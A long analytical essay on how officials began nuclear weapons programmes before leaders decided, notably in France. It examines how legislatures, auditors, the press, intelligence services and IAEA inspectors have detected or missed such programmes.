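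Papers addressed to the leader are the best evidence. The British Academy's *Documents* lists a note of 31 December 1946 from the official in charge of atomic production, and another on atomic weapons research that Edward Bridges, a senior civil servant, sent to Attlee the day before GEN 163 met. Even if the minutes were lost, these papers would show that officials had put the question to ministers. For France in early 1956, the equivalent would be a briefing for Mollet describing what the bureau was doing.

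Refusals are nearly as useful. In March 1944 Churchill rejected a proposal that he tell the service ministers about the wartime bomb project. His written reply, "I do not agree", proves that he was deliberately keeping them in ignorance. Andersson's refusal in 1960 to pay for weapon design similarly shows that he had considered where the limit lay.

Whom the officials were deceiving can also help show what ministers knew. The cover story for the French laboratory estate was aimed at the sellers, the neighbours and anyone who read the accounts, so the prime minister could still have known everything. But a minister who asked for South Korea's records would have received the same false 1982 inventory as an inspector.

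A leader's reaction to news of the work is weaker evidence of whether they knew about it. A leader who did not know might order an inquiry, punish someone or change the rules, but might also be pleased and let the work continue. One who did know can pretend to be surprised.

Even good archives are incomplete. Bevin's best-known remark, that Britain had to have a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it, is not in the GEN 75 minutes. The British Academy traces it to a scientific adviser who recalled it on television in 1982. South Africa's archives are far less complete, because its government burned the nuclear programme's plans, design papers and history of decisions before it announced that the programme had existed. A historian can therefore conclude almost nothing from the lack of a recorded decision there.

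Some leaders know that a programme exists and avoid learning more. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists behind India's test, recalled that Gandhi asked no questions at the secret meetings of early 1974 and did not explain her approval. She certainly knew about the test. But a leader who behaved like this much earlier in a programme, when there was less to approve, would be very hard to distinguish from one who did not know about it.

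### What do the theories predict?

Sagan gave three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons. The usual one is that a state facing a serious threat, especially a nuclear one, builds a bomb for security unless an ally will protect it. The second is domestic politics. The third is that norms lead leaders to want the bomb as a symbol of a modern state, much as some poor countries want a national airline.

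The domestic politics model is closest to the argument that officials lead. Scientists in a state laboratory favour a weapon because the work is exciting and brings in money. They find or create sponsors in the armed forces, and this coalition then wins over politicians by influencing how they see the costs and benefits. Sagan calls the resulting programmes "solutions looking for a problem" and treats foreign threats as opportunities for them. If he is right, work should start before the threat that leaders later cite, and military planners should get involved late.

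South Africa fits both predictions. President F. W. de Klerk later attributed the programme to the Soviet threat, especially the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975, but Vorster had approved the devices in 1974. The scientists did not consult the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

Sagan thinks Gandhi's domestic troubles did more than China to bring about India's nuclear test. Her popularity had fallen to a record low by early 1974, and it rose by a third in the month after the test. This is suggestive, but a leader may benefit from a test without having ordered it for that reason, and Sagan accepts that he has not proved his case. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues in reply that security concerns underlie both domestic politics and norms. That may well explain why French politicians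 came to support the bomb after Suez, but it does little to explain why a bureau was already working on a design two years earlier.

A more serious weakness, which Sagan acknowledges, is that nobody has a good theory of when these coalitions succeed. Sweden and France both had officers and scientists who wanted a bomb, and both planned reactors that would have supplied the material for it, but only France built a bomb.

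Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) identifies four strategies that states use to pursue nuclear weapons. A hedger keeps the option of building them open. A sprinter builds as fast as it can and makes little effort to hide its aim. A sheltered pursuer builds while a great power protects it from interference, as the United States protected Israel. A hider conceals the work from foreign powers that might attack.

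*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book, explains how he predicts which strategy a state will choose. A state without an acute threat acquires the technology for nuclear weapons but goes no further. If it faces a threat but a great power guarantees its security, it prepares to build weapons only if the guarantee fails. If it faces a threat without a guarantee and its politicians disagree, it stops just short of building them, a strategy Narang calls hard hedging. If its politicians come to agree, it goes on to build them.

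This describes Sweden well, and Narang classes it as a hard hedger. He calls Brazil a "technical hedger", a state with the means for a weapon but no central plan, where only the fringes were interested in the bomb. That description fits officers working ahead of their president well. But Narang also calls hedging an "intentional, political choice", which is hard to apply to a country whose leaders had not made that choice.

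France fits less well. Narang classes it as a sprinter, which is reasonable for the years after Suez. But in 1955 its politicians did not agree on a bomb, and officials called their work "studies". Narang treats each state as having one strategy at a time, but in an early start officials may be building while leaders are still hedging. His hiders conceal their programmes from foreign enemies, and he has no separate category for a programme hidden from the country's own cabinet.

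In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans gives leaders the central role and calls acquiring the bomb a "revolutionary decision". Leaders cannot calculate its consequences, so they rely on their sense of what the nation is and how it compares with its rivals. Those most likely to choose the bomb see their country as locked in opposition to another and at least its equal. This theory would explain why dozens of states that could have built nuclear weapons did not. It also predicts that a programme will start when such a leader takes office, on a date that historians can find.

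Hymans attributes France's decision to Mendès France and dates it to December 1954. But the meeting held that month left the decision to the cabinet, and the work later continued despite Mollet's opposition. Hymans's theory may better explain why leaders eventually approve a weapon than who begins work on it.

His later book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), argues that nuclear projects go well when leaders respect the professional autonomy of scientists and engineers, and badly when they interfere. If so, a programme that officials run by themselves may have a technical advantage over one that a leader directs. The success of France's largely autonomous atomic energy commission is consistent with this.

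No single motive seems enough to explain the French bomb programme. *The French Fourth Republic's Decision to Build a Bomb*, a Stanford thesis, compares prestige, party politics, rivalry between agencies and relations with allies at four points between 1952 and 1958. It finds that prestige was necessary throughout, which supports Sagan's third explanation. But prestige can motivate an agency head as easily as a prime minister, so this finding doesn't show which of them led.

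### Did France have a strategy for its bomb?

Pelopidas and Philippe argue in *Unfit for purpose* that France ordered weapons before settling their military purpose, the reverse of what we would expect if leaders had chosen the bomb for a clear military purpose. The contract for the first prototype of the Mirage IV, the aircraft that would carry the bomb, dates from April 1957, a year before Gaillard ordered preparations for a test. General Philippe Maurin, a former head of the air force staff, said that France had no concept of nuclear defence at the time. In November 1961, when fifty of the bombers were on order, the chief of the defence staff told the prime minister that none of the service chiefs had yet made a useful study of which weapons France needed.

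The aircraft did not suit the strategy France eventually announced, which was to deter the Soviet Union without allied help. The air force had wanted a larger version. Pierre Guillaumat, formerly head of the atomic energy commission and by then minister of the armies, cancelled the larger version in August 1959 because of the engineering risks, the cost and its need for American engines. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that, after refuelling in the air, the smaller aircraft would still have been 1,350 miles from Moscow with enough fuel to fly at most 860 more.

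They also find that officials misinformed de Gaulle about the bomber's performance and about the need for enriched uranium as well as plutonium. They believe that a group of officials and industrialists ran the programme and "needed a leader to act behind". When de Gaulle said that two of the three parts of the planned nuclear force were unnecessary, officials ignored him. Alain Peyrefitte, one of de Gaulle's former ministers, later wrote that France had made its decision "under administrative hypnosis".

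This is strong evidence that officials controlled technical information, and it shows that a leader can consent to a programme without knowing what it can do. It is weaker evidence that officials started the bomb programme on their own, because most of it comes from after 1958, when de Gaulle had publicly made the weapon a priority. Peyrefitte, as a former minister, may also have preferred to blame the administration.

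A poor deterrent may still have had a purpose. De Gaulle told Peyrefitte in 1963 that the force was a "starter" that would draw the United States into a war over Europe. Pelopidas and Philippe accept that French leaders thought this way, but they argue that this purpose came after the hardware and differed from the one France announced. We would expect both if engineers had been choosing the hardware while politicians put off the decision.

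### Programmes that ministers stopped quietly

All these cases are known because the country built a weapon, or because a journalist, an inspector or a new president revealed the work. If a minister discovered a design study and told the laboratory to stop, neither the minister nor the laboratory's director would have a reason to announce it, and the records would stay secret.

Sarabhai's order to stop India's explosives project could easily have disappeared in this way. We know about it largely because India later exploded a device, which made the programme's earlier history worth investigating, and because Ramanna wrote his memoirs. Shaw makes a related criticism, that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons and so cannot explain why most countries never did.

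If ministers have quietly stopped many such projects, they control their officials better than the famous cases suggest, and are less swayed by nearly finished work than the French case suggests. But the known cases also leave out projects that ended without any minister finding out, which would be evidence of weaker control. Nobody knows how many there were of either kind. A historian could look for them in the records of atomic agencies and defence laboratories, where the only trace might be a cancelled order for special materials or a team that suddenly changed subject.

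## Why do parliaments miss such programmes, and what has exposed them?

Officials led, or supposedly led, the early work in five of the countries discussed so far, and parliament didn't expose it in any of them. Journalists usually did, although in South Korea international inspectors did. The Swedish and Brazilian inquiries came only after press reports.

Legislatures do have tools for controlling military work, but these act at different stages and fail for different reasons.

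| Tool | What it can see | What defeats it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The amount requested and the heading it comes under | A heading that is vague, or true but incomplete | Before the money goes out |
| Reporting duties | Programmes that a department has declared | Work that nobody has classed as a programme; waivers | Before a start, or once a year |
| Committee hearings | Whatever witnesses are willing to answer | Not knowing what to ask; refusals | At any time |
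| Audit | Payments, contracts and assets | Missing records; payments through another body | After the end of the year |
| Inquiries | Archives and the people involved | Lost papers; investigators who depend on the government | Usually after somebody has exposed the work |

### What a budget vote can see

The budget vote looks like the strongest of these tools, because an agency cannot lawfully spend money the legislature has not granted. But legislators vote on an amount and a description, and the description may leave out the part that matters.

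A parliament can miss a military programme even when nobody has misled it. For example, an atomic agency might ask for a reactor to generate electricity, and the reactor would also make plutonium. Legislators could approve it, and an auditor could later confirm that the agency spent the money as promised. The French deputies who funded the plutonium plan of 1952, however, knew of the military possibility because a Communist amendment had raised it.

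When a vague heading such as "research" or "production" hides a weapon, a suspicious legislator can ask for a breakdown, and an honest breakdown would reveal it. But a breakdown of the reactor's costs would show only concrete, fuel and salaries, so the legislator would have to ask what else the reactor could do, who wanted it to do that, and whether they had influenced the design.

It can also be hard to know which budgets to search. LondonLovesBusiness' *Intelligence budgets, tax bills and Ukraine aid, the hidden spending* reports that Britain counts money from outside its defence ministry, including the intelligence agencies' budgets, towards its NATO spending target. Ministers have refused to say which public bodies contribute or how much.

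### How the Manhattan Project got its money

President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so officials did not begin it ahead of a government decision. But it is the best documented case of a legislature paying for a weapon that almost none of its members had heard of.

At first the army largely avoided asking Congress for new money for the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee that supervised the project, wrote to the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942). He advised that Roosevelt ask Congress for at least $315 million early in 1943. But General Leslie Groves, the project's director, later recalled that it at first used money the War Department already had. The department needed new funds only for the budget years 1945 and 1946, the first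 of which began in July 1944. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves at length and names the legislators who knew about the project.

Three of them were leaders of the House of Representatives: the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, and the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Early in 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, went to see them with Bush and General George Marshall, the chief of staff. Stimson explained the finances and schedule, Marshall described the project's place in American war plans, and Bush covered the science and what the weapon might do. The three leaders approved without reservation.

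Four senators had their own briefing that June. They were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. According to Pry, Marshall also briefed them, but this is probably wrong. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who studied the funding, says Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not come.

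The War Department told Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it would put its requests, and he told McCormack and Martin. The three then told a few members of the House Appropriations Committee that nobody should question these items, which they had discussed with Stimson and Marshall. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million in this way under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found nobody who had asked about the money.

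Seven of the 531 members of Congress therefore knew what the money was for. A larger number knew enough to ask about it. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy at the War Department, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he and Marshall had mentioned the project in general terms to a House subcommittee in closed sessions. In February 1945 he told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and needed more. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members did not object.

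Other members had heard about the project from their constituents. It employed 120,000 people, and the army had struggled to recruit them. Patterson reported rumours of waste and expensive housing, and a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

Two legislators pressed hard enough to worry the War Department. A Senate committee on waste in the war effort, chaired by Harry Truman, decided to inspect the plutonium site near Pasco, in Washington state. The department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to wait until after the war. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, used to visit military sites at his own expense. According to Edmondson, who cites Thomas's memoir, Engel realised something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, because the army would not let him in.

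Engel told Patterson in February 1945 that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which would have been accurate without revealing anything about a bomb. Patterson also suggested letting a few reliable legislators visit, and Engel eventually went to Oak Ridge with a small group. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson advises some scepticism about Groves's stories.

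The Manhattan Project had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946. Congress did not learn what it was paying for until the army used the bomb, but Representative Engel and Senator Truman came close to finding out, because the project was so large that they noticed its land, workers and closed gates. A French deputy would have had far less to notice in the first year of France's bomb bureau.

### Chevaline and the £250 million rule

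Britain kept a smaller nuclear project, Chevaline, from its Parliament in peacetime. This 1970s upgrade was meant to help the warheads on Britain's Polaris missiles get past the Soviet defences around Moscow. A few ministers in both Conservative and Labour governments knew about it, so it too was secret but authorised. Most members of Parliament learned of it in January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons that it would cost about £1 billion. The upgraded missiles went to sea two years later.

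The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, reported on Chevaline in 1982. It found that the defence ministry had included the project's costs in its annual estimates in the normal way but had never identified them as Chevaline's, because no rule required it to. So Parliament had voted the money every year without knowing that the project existed. The committee criticised the ministry for not telling Parliament about a project of this size or that its cost had risen far above the first estimates.

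The same year, the ministry agreed to report secret projects costing more than £250 million to the committee, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024). The agreement was very probably a response to Chevaline, and under it the committee would have learned of that project long before the bill reached £1 billion. The agreement is much less useful for detecting work that officials begin before a formal decision, because a design study costs a small fraction of £250 million. By the time a project passes that figure, its managers have usually placed the main contracts.

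The committee itself complains in its 2024 report that such arrangements often provide for Parliament to be informed but not consulted, and that some would leave no record of their use. The information might also go to only one or two members, in an oral briefing.

### American special access programmes

In the United States, the Pentagon's duty to report a programme to Congress depends on how tightly it restricts access to the programme, not on what the programme costs. A special access programme is a classified programme with tighter limits on access than its classification level requires. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (10 U.S.C. 119) requires the secretary of defence to report on these programmes to the defence committees by 1 March each year. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119* lists the recipients as the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers and their defence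 subcommittees.

A new programme may not begin until the department has notified these committees and 30 days have passed. This rule is stronger than the British agreement, because it applies before a programme starts and has no minimum cost. But the programme does not need the committees' approval. If they object, they have those 30 days to persuade the secretary, and after that they would have to stop the programme through legislation or the budget.

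The secretary can also leave details of a programme out of the reports, case by case, if including them would harm national security. Such programmes are usually called "waived". The U.S. Code then requires the secretary to give the missing information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee. That makes eight people for the four full committees, or up to twelve with the subcommittees, not many more than the seven who knew about the Manhattan Project.

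These members lead the committees that write the defence bills, so they can question the secretary and try to cut a programme's money in the classified parts of those bills. But a cut needs votes, and they cannot tell most of their colleagues what the programme is. They may also be unable to judge what they hear. In July 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer. Britain's Public Accounts Committee has the same worry about one-to-one briefings, because the person briefed cannot take advice, respond in a formal report or follow the project over the years.

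The waiver in section 119 covers the contents of the reports, not the 30-day notice. Two neighbouring laws are less strict. Under the U.S. Code, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads can waive both the notice and the wait, though it must then tell the committees' leaders. A different set of secrecy controls at the Pentagon has its own 30-day rule. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the secretary may start early if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm, but must explain this to the committees within 10 days.

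These duties begin when somebody decides that a piece of work is a programme and needs special protection. An office that does a design study under ordinary secrecy, or as part of a programme the committees already know about, may have nothing new to report. The law is therefore better at catching a programme that the Pentagon's leaders have chosen to start than one that officials are drifting into.

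### Can a closed committee keep the secret?

Officials have a serious reason not to tell legislators about a new weapon. It may lose much of its value if an enemy learns of it early, and anyone who knows about it could leak the information. Even the seven legislators of 1944 were a risk. Rayburn told a historian that he once caught one of them looking guilty while talking to a reporter. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about the secret, and the reporter didn't. People in Congress told Edmondson that the secret would get out today because some member would want the attention. She is less sure, because in her experience senior members of the security committees tend to keep secrets.

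The usual reply is that a small committee meeting in private can check the work without publishing it. The Public Accounts Committee points to Norway, where a parliamentary committee can receive reports on classified defence spending, and to the US Congress, which holds closed hearings. It also argues that secret projects suffer the same delays and overspending as public ones, so a government that shuts out Parliament loses a useful warning of these problems.

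The Manhattan Project gives this reply some support. Pry points out that Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its secrecy. The project had 120,000 employees, so telling a few dozen more legislators would have added little to the risk. Unlike most employees, however, the legislators would have known the purpose of the whole project.

The case for secrecy is weaker when officials begin work on a weapon before ministers have considered it. The case depends on somebody with the authority to decide having weighed the danger of a leak against the value of oversight. Without ministers, nobody with that authority has done so, and the officials are keeping the legislature out on their own judgement.

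In June 2026 the British government agreed to set up a closed committee for nuclear weapons spending. The Public Accounts Committee had recommended one for sensitive spending in general in April 2024, and followed this up in July 2025 with its *Letter to the Prime Minister relating to the gaps in parliamentary scrutiny*. By then the nuclear programme had become too large to overlook. The Public Accounts Committee's *Drift at the MoD* puts its spending at £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget, and forecasts a share of up to a quarter in coming years.

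In a letter of 5 June, the UK Government (2026) set tight terms for the new committee. The prime minister would appoint its members, who would meet only in private. They would publish only an annual summary of their work, agreed with the government, and would report their findings only to the prime minister and the defence secretary. The Public Accounts Committee had asked for a more independent committee, with members appointed by the House of Commons and accountable to it. In a second letter on 25 June, signed by a different defence secretary, Jarvis and Campbell (2026) added that the new committee would have no power to share information with other committees, though it could appoint specialist advisers.

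This design might suit a programme that officials had begun by themselves, because the committee would tell the prime minister and the defence secretary, who would need to know. It would do little about another Chevaline, where ministers already knew. The committee's members would learn of the project but could report it only to people who knew about it.

The committee would also have to find the work before it could scrutinise it, and officials may soon have more freedom to begin such work. Allison (2026), in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money*, reports that the nuclear programme spent £12 billion in 2025–26 from a protected budget, with more spending authority delegated to it than before. The government says this speeds up decisions, and it probably does, partly because fewer people outside the programme have to agree to them. In September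 2026 the defence secretary was still working with Parliament to set up the committee.

The Public Accounts Committee found two main gaps in 2024: nuclear weapons and the special forces. The ministry was planning to spend over £1.1 billion on new equipment and other support for the special forces, and had refused to give the Defence Committee more details. The planned committee would not cover this spending, or secret military research outside the nuclear programme.

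### What auditors find

Auditors check a department's accounts after it has spent the money. They can trace a payment to a contractor or ask to see a building, so they do not have to rely on what a minister tells a committee. But they mainly check whether the department spent the money lawfully and recorded it properly, and spending on a weapons study can pass both tests.

Britain's recent defence accounts show how long even a plain error can last. The Public Accounts Committee (2026) heard in March that the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, had qualified his opinion of the 2024–25 accounts on two issues, meaning he could not fully vouch for them. According to Beyond the Vote's *Fifth Report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings, the ministry lacked proper records for £6.1 billion of the assets it claimed to own. It had also been misclassifying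 spending at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, since 2007. Feasibility work, which the ministry had wrongly recorded as creating assets, accounted for 85 per cent of the overstatement.

Britain's warhead maker described feasibility studies wrongly in its accounts for about eighteen years. This looks like poor bookkeeping, and there is no sign that anyone was hiding a weapon. But a programme begun before a formal decision is most likely to start with such studies, and an auditor would have had to look well beyond the accounts to learn what they were for.

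Payments made through another body, like those for the French bureau's estate, are even harder to find. A single auditor who examines both bodies has the best chance of catching them, by comparing what each has paid for with what it uses.

### The press and freedom-of-information requests

In the known cases, the press has done better than legislatures at exposing these programmes, but usually late. The Swedish press reported on the country's weapons research about thirteen years after it had wound down, and Brazil's test shaft was reported about seven years into the navy's project. Only the American proposal for a new anthrax strain came out early enough for the public to object before a final decision.

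Reporters can also choose not to publish. When House Speaker Rayburn took the reporter aside during the war and asked him to drop his astonishing story, the reporter had only one source for it. The government was also censoring the press far more heavily than it could today.

Freedom-of-information laws give anyone a right to ask for official records, but defence is one of their weakest areas. The American law exempts properly classified information. The British law exempts information that would be likely to harm defence, unless the public interest in releasing it is greater, and exempts material from the intelligence agencies whatever the public interest. In both countries an agency can refuse even to confirm that it holds a record, which is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to find out whether a programme exists.

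British Pugwash complains in *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026) that secrecy severely limits what the British defence ministry tells Parliament and people who request information about nuclear weapons. The ministry cited national security when it omitted the planned in-service dates of upgraded weapons from its project data for 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had sent Parliament an annual update on the upgrades since 2011, but British Pugwash says none appeared for 2023 or 2024. The group campaigns for more openness, but the Public Accounts Committee, which has less reason to exaggerate, also found that the update had little detail.

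Requests for documents are more promising on the civilian side of dual-use work, where a research council or laboratory may have to release a grant or building plan that a defence ministry could withhold. These papers would rarely mention a weapon, but they could show that a civilian project had bought equipment it did not need, or that a military office had helped to write the specification.

### Legal protection for people who report secret work

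An insider could save a reporter or a committee years of searching. Insiders have some legal protection if they go to the legislature, but much less if they go to the press.

Under a 1996 provision in the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for certain people in intelligence work must not bar them from disclosing information to Congress, or to an authorised official when the disclosure is essential to reporting a breach of American law. Neither exception covers disclosures to newspapers, so the officials who described the germ projects to the New York Times had good reason to stay anonymous, as most of them did.

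British law is stricter. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant or contractor who makes a damaging disclosure about defence without authority commits a crime, and cannot use the public interest as a defence. Employment law protects many other whistleblowers, but it excludes members of the armed forces and anyone whose disclosure is itself a crime. Clive Ponting, a defence ministry official, was tried for sending a member of Parliament papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. A jury acquitted him in 1985, although the judge had all but told it to convict. The 1989 act replaced the section under which he was tried.

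When officials start a programme before any government decision, reporting it through official channels can be awkward, because the superiors who would receive the report may have started the work themselves. Employees may also not realise there is anything to report. A physicist at Bruyères-le-Châtel in the spring of 1956 knew that France was working on a bomb, but he probably assumed the government had ordered it, and he would have had no easy way of finding out that the prime minister did not want one.

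## How have outsiders found hidden weapons programmes, and how often were they wrong?

A foreign intelligence service that suspects a secret weapons programme would most like to find the ministerial order that started it, which a spy might copy or an intercepted message might mention. If officials began the work themselves, there is no such order to find. Eavesdropping on ministers could even mislead the service, because they might sincerely say that their country was not building a weapon. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies, wrote for Good Authority that whether a country wants nuclear weapons "might not even be known to its leaders".

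Analysts have still often estimated whether a government had decided to build a weapon and how long it would need after deciding. In October 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments, reported that India could make a nuclear weapon twelve to eighteen months after deciding to, and that as far as it knew India had not decided. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German estimates, quotes this and many similar judgements. Such estimates give little warning if officials do most of the work before the decision. By August 1972 American analysts thought that India might need between a few days and a year to carry out a test after deciding on one. Neither the Americans nor the British warned of India's test in May 1974.

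### Traces and their innocent explanations

When there is no formal order to intercept, outsiders have to infer a programme's purpose from its organisation, money, people, sites and materials. *Producing a First Nuclear Weapon* describes a bomb project as a set of linked tasks, from making uranium metal to acquiring a missile, that need careful scheduling if the project is to stay secret. Each task leaves traces, but nearly all of them could have an innocent explanation.

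| Trace | Stage at which it appears | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A new unit with an uninformative name, outside the usual chain of command | Study | Protection research; an ordinary reorganisation |
| Unexplained payments between agencies | Study and development | Another secret project; poor bookkeeping |
| Specialists who stop publishing or move to the same place | Study and development | Commercial secrecy; better jobs |
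| Orders placed through front companies | Development | Avoiding sanctions; buying for a different weapon |
| A guarded site with heavy digging or large power lines | Development | Conventional arms; a mine; a bunker |
| A reactor or enrichment plant larger than civilian needs | Development, or earlier if it began as a civilian project | Future power stations; national pride; submarine fuel |
| Explosives tests with very fast cameras | Development | Conventional shells; mining research |
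| Particles of plutonium or enriched uranium | Once work with the material begins | Permitted research; contaminated second-hand equipment |
| A deep shaft or instrumented tower in a remote place | Preparation for a test | Oil drilling; waste storage |
| Aircraft or missiles fitted for an unusual load, with special crews | Deployment | Conventional bombs; an ally's weapons |

Officials are most likely to act before their ministers have decided at the study stage, when a programme's traces are least specific. France's bomb bureau, for example, began in 1955 with five employees and a country estate. A foreign observer who noticed both would have had little reason to suspect a bomb programme.

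Purchases are more revealing, especially if the buyer tries to hide them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how smugglers set up front companies, forge documents and launder money, but still leave traces in public trade and company data. The Initiative ran a two-year pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, to find those traces. This method works best against a country that has to import in secret, and less well where officials can order equipment openly for a civilian laboratory, because they don't need a front company.

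Satellites can show that someone is digging, how deep, and with what building materials. But searching a country the size of Iran without a lead is very hard, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, so an analyst usually needs a tip about where to look. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development*, a dissertation, proposes a way to combine such clues. The analyst sorts the observed signs, judges whether someone is maintaining a long-term deception, and then decides where to look for more evidence. Governments also hide plenty of lawful military work, so detecting a deception does not show what is being hidden.

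Outsiders can also find real signs of weapons work but misjudge who wants the weapon. In 1985 West German intelligence passed on an unconfirmed report that India's leaders had told the country's main atomic research centre to continue work on a thermonuclear weapon. India did set up a high-level committee to study a nuclear arsenal around that time. But according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, the prime minister opposed an arsenal and was probably using the committee to put off the people who wanted one.

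### What the CIA knew about France

American intelligence had been interested in French atomic work since 1946, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2006). The fullest early account is the CIA's secret report *The French Nuclear Weapons Program*, dated 13 November 1959. By then de Gaulle had publicly given the bomb a high priority for over a year, and France tested its first bomb three months later.

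The report dates French research with weapons applications to about 1954, and the decision to complete and test a weapon to 1958. But elsewhere it says the decision to manufacture weapons apparently came in November 1956, after Suez. It also takes the 1952 plutonium plan as a sign of a general intention to develop weapons. American analysts therefore had much the same trouble dating the decision as historians have had since, and for the same reason.

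They did well on what they could observe or calculate. They knew that the test would take place near Reggane, that the device would use plutonium, and roughly how much plutonium France had. They expected France could test by November 1959, three months before it did. Their worst physical estimate was of the explosion's force, which they put at about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, less than a third of the actual figure.

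They knew much less about the people. The report says that "the principal scientists involved have never been identified". This slightly understates what they knew, because the report names the directors of the laboratories at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Vaujours, and describes Paul Chanson as reportedly one of the "guiding lights" of the project. Chanson had indeed helped write the plan that Mendès France received in December 1954. But the released text, from which the CIA has removed some passages, does not mention Colonel Buchalet, who had been running the bomb organisation for nearly five years. It also uses a name for the organisation that France had dropped fourteen months earlier.

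The released text also does not mention the meeting of December 1954 or the protocols of 1955 and 1956, which would have shown who had authorised what. A reader in Washington could have learned a good deal from it about France's reactors, but almost nothing about whether ministers or officials were in charge.

A later American study, summarised in NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964), dates the weapons research programme to 1956 and attributes a 1954 change in French policy to the discovery of large uranium deposits. The uranium certainly made an independent programme easier, and foreigners could see mines much more easily than arguments inside a ministry. But French records give far more weight to military planners, the atomic energy commission and rivalry with allies.

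Richelson recounts that the United States later watched the French programme with satellites, U-2 spy planes, drones, intercepted messages, ships near the Pacific test site and aircraft that collected debris from explosions. These are national technical means, a state's own methods of watching another without its consent. Most of them detect large sites or explosions, and Buchalet's bureau had neither in 1955.

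### How inspectors check nuclear material

Inspectors have an advantage over spies because the state has agreed to let them in. Safeguards are the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes their formal objective, which is timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection.

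Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how a standard agreement works:

1. The state declares nearly every facility that holds nuclear material. Mines, mills and some waste sites are exempt.
2. The operators keep accounts of the material in each part of a facility, and the state reports them to the agency.
3. Inspectors visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on how quickly the material could go into a bomb, and sometimes at random. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
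4. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats the measurements or requests wider access.
5. If it still cannot verify that the state is complying, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, and other states decide what to do.

For the most sensitive nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a safeguards agreement. But inspectors under a standard agreement mainly check what the state has declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and routine inspections did not reveal them.

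The Additional Protocol, which the agency's members agreed on in 1997 in response to Iraq, addresses this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, other buildings on nuclear sites, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, although the state may offer a nearby place if it cannot give access.

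Environmental sampling looks for the traces that work with nuclear material almost always leaves. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium, often far too small to see, and measures the proportions of their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. These proportions differ between natural uranium, reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium. The agency compares the results with what the state has reported, and a few particles can show that someone enriched uranium well beyond the declared level.

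Equipment can carry uranium particles from one site to another, so a sample can mislead inspectors about where the uranium was enriched. In 2003 Iran allowed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, only after renovating it, and inspectors still found highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency later tested parts from Pakistan, and the results supported this explanation for most of the particles. Iran had still concealed the imports and the work at Kalaye, but the sample alone would have suggested that it had made highly enriched uranium itself.

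The Additional Protocol has rarely been tested. Baker (2023) finds no known case of a state trying to build a secret plant to produce nuclear material while it had a protocol in force. Nuclear inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies for most of their leads, and they take time to reach conclusions. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

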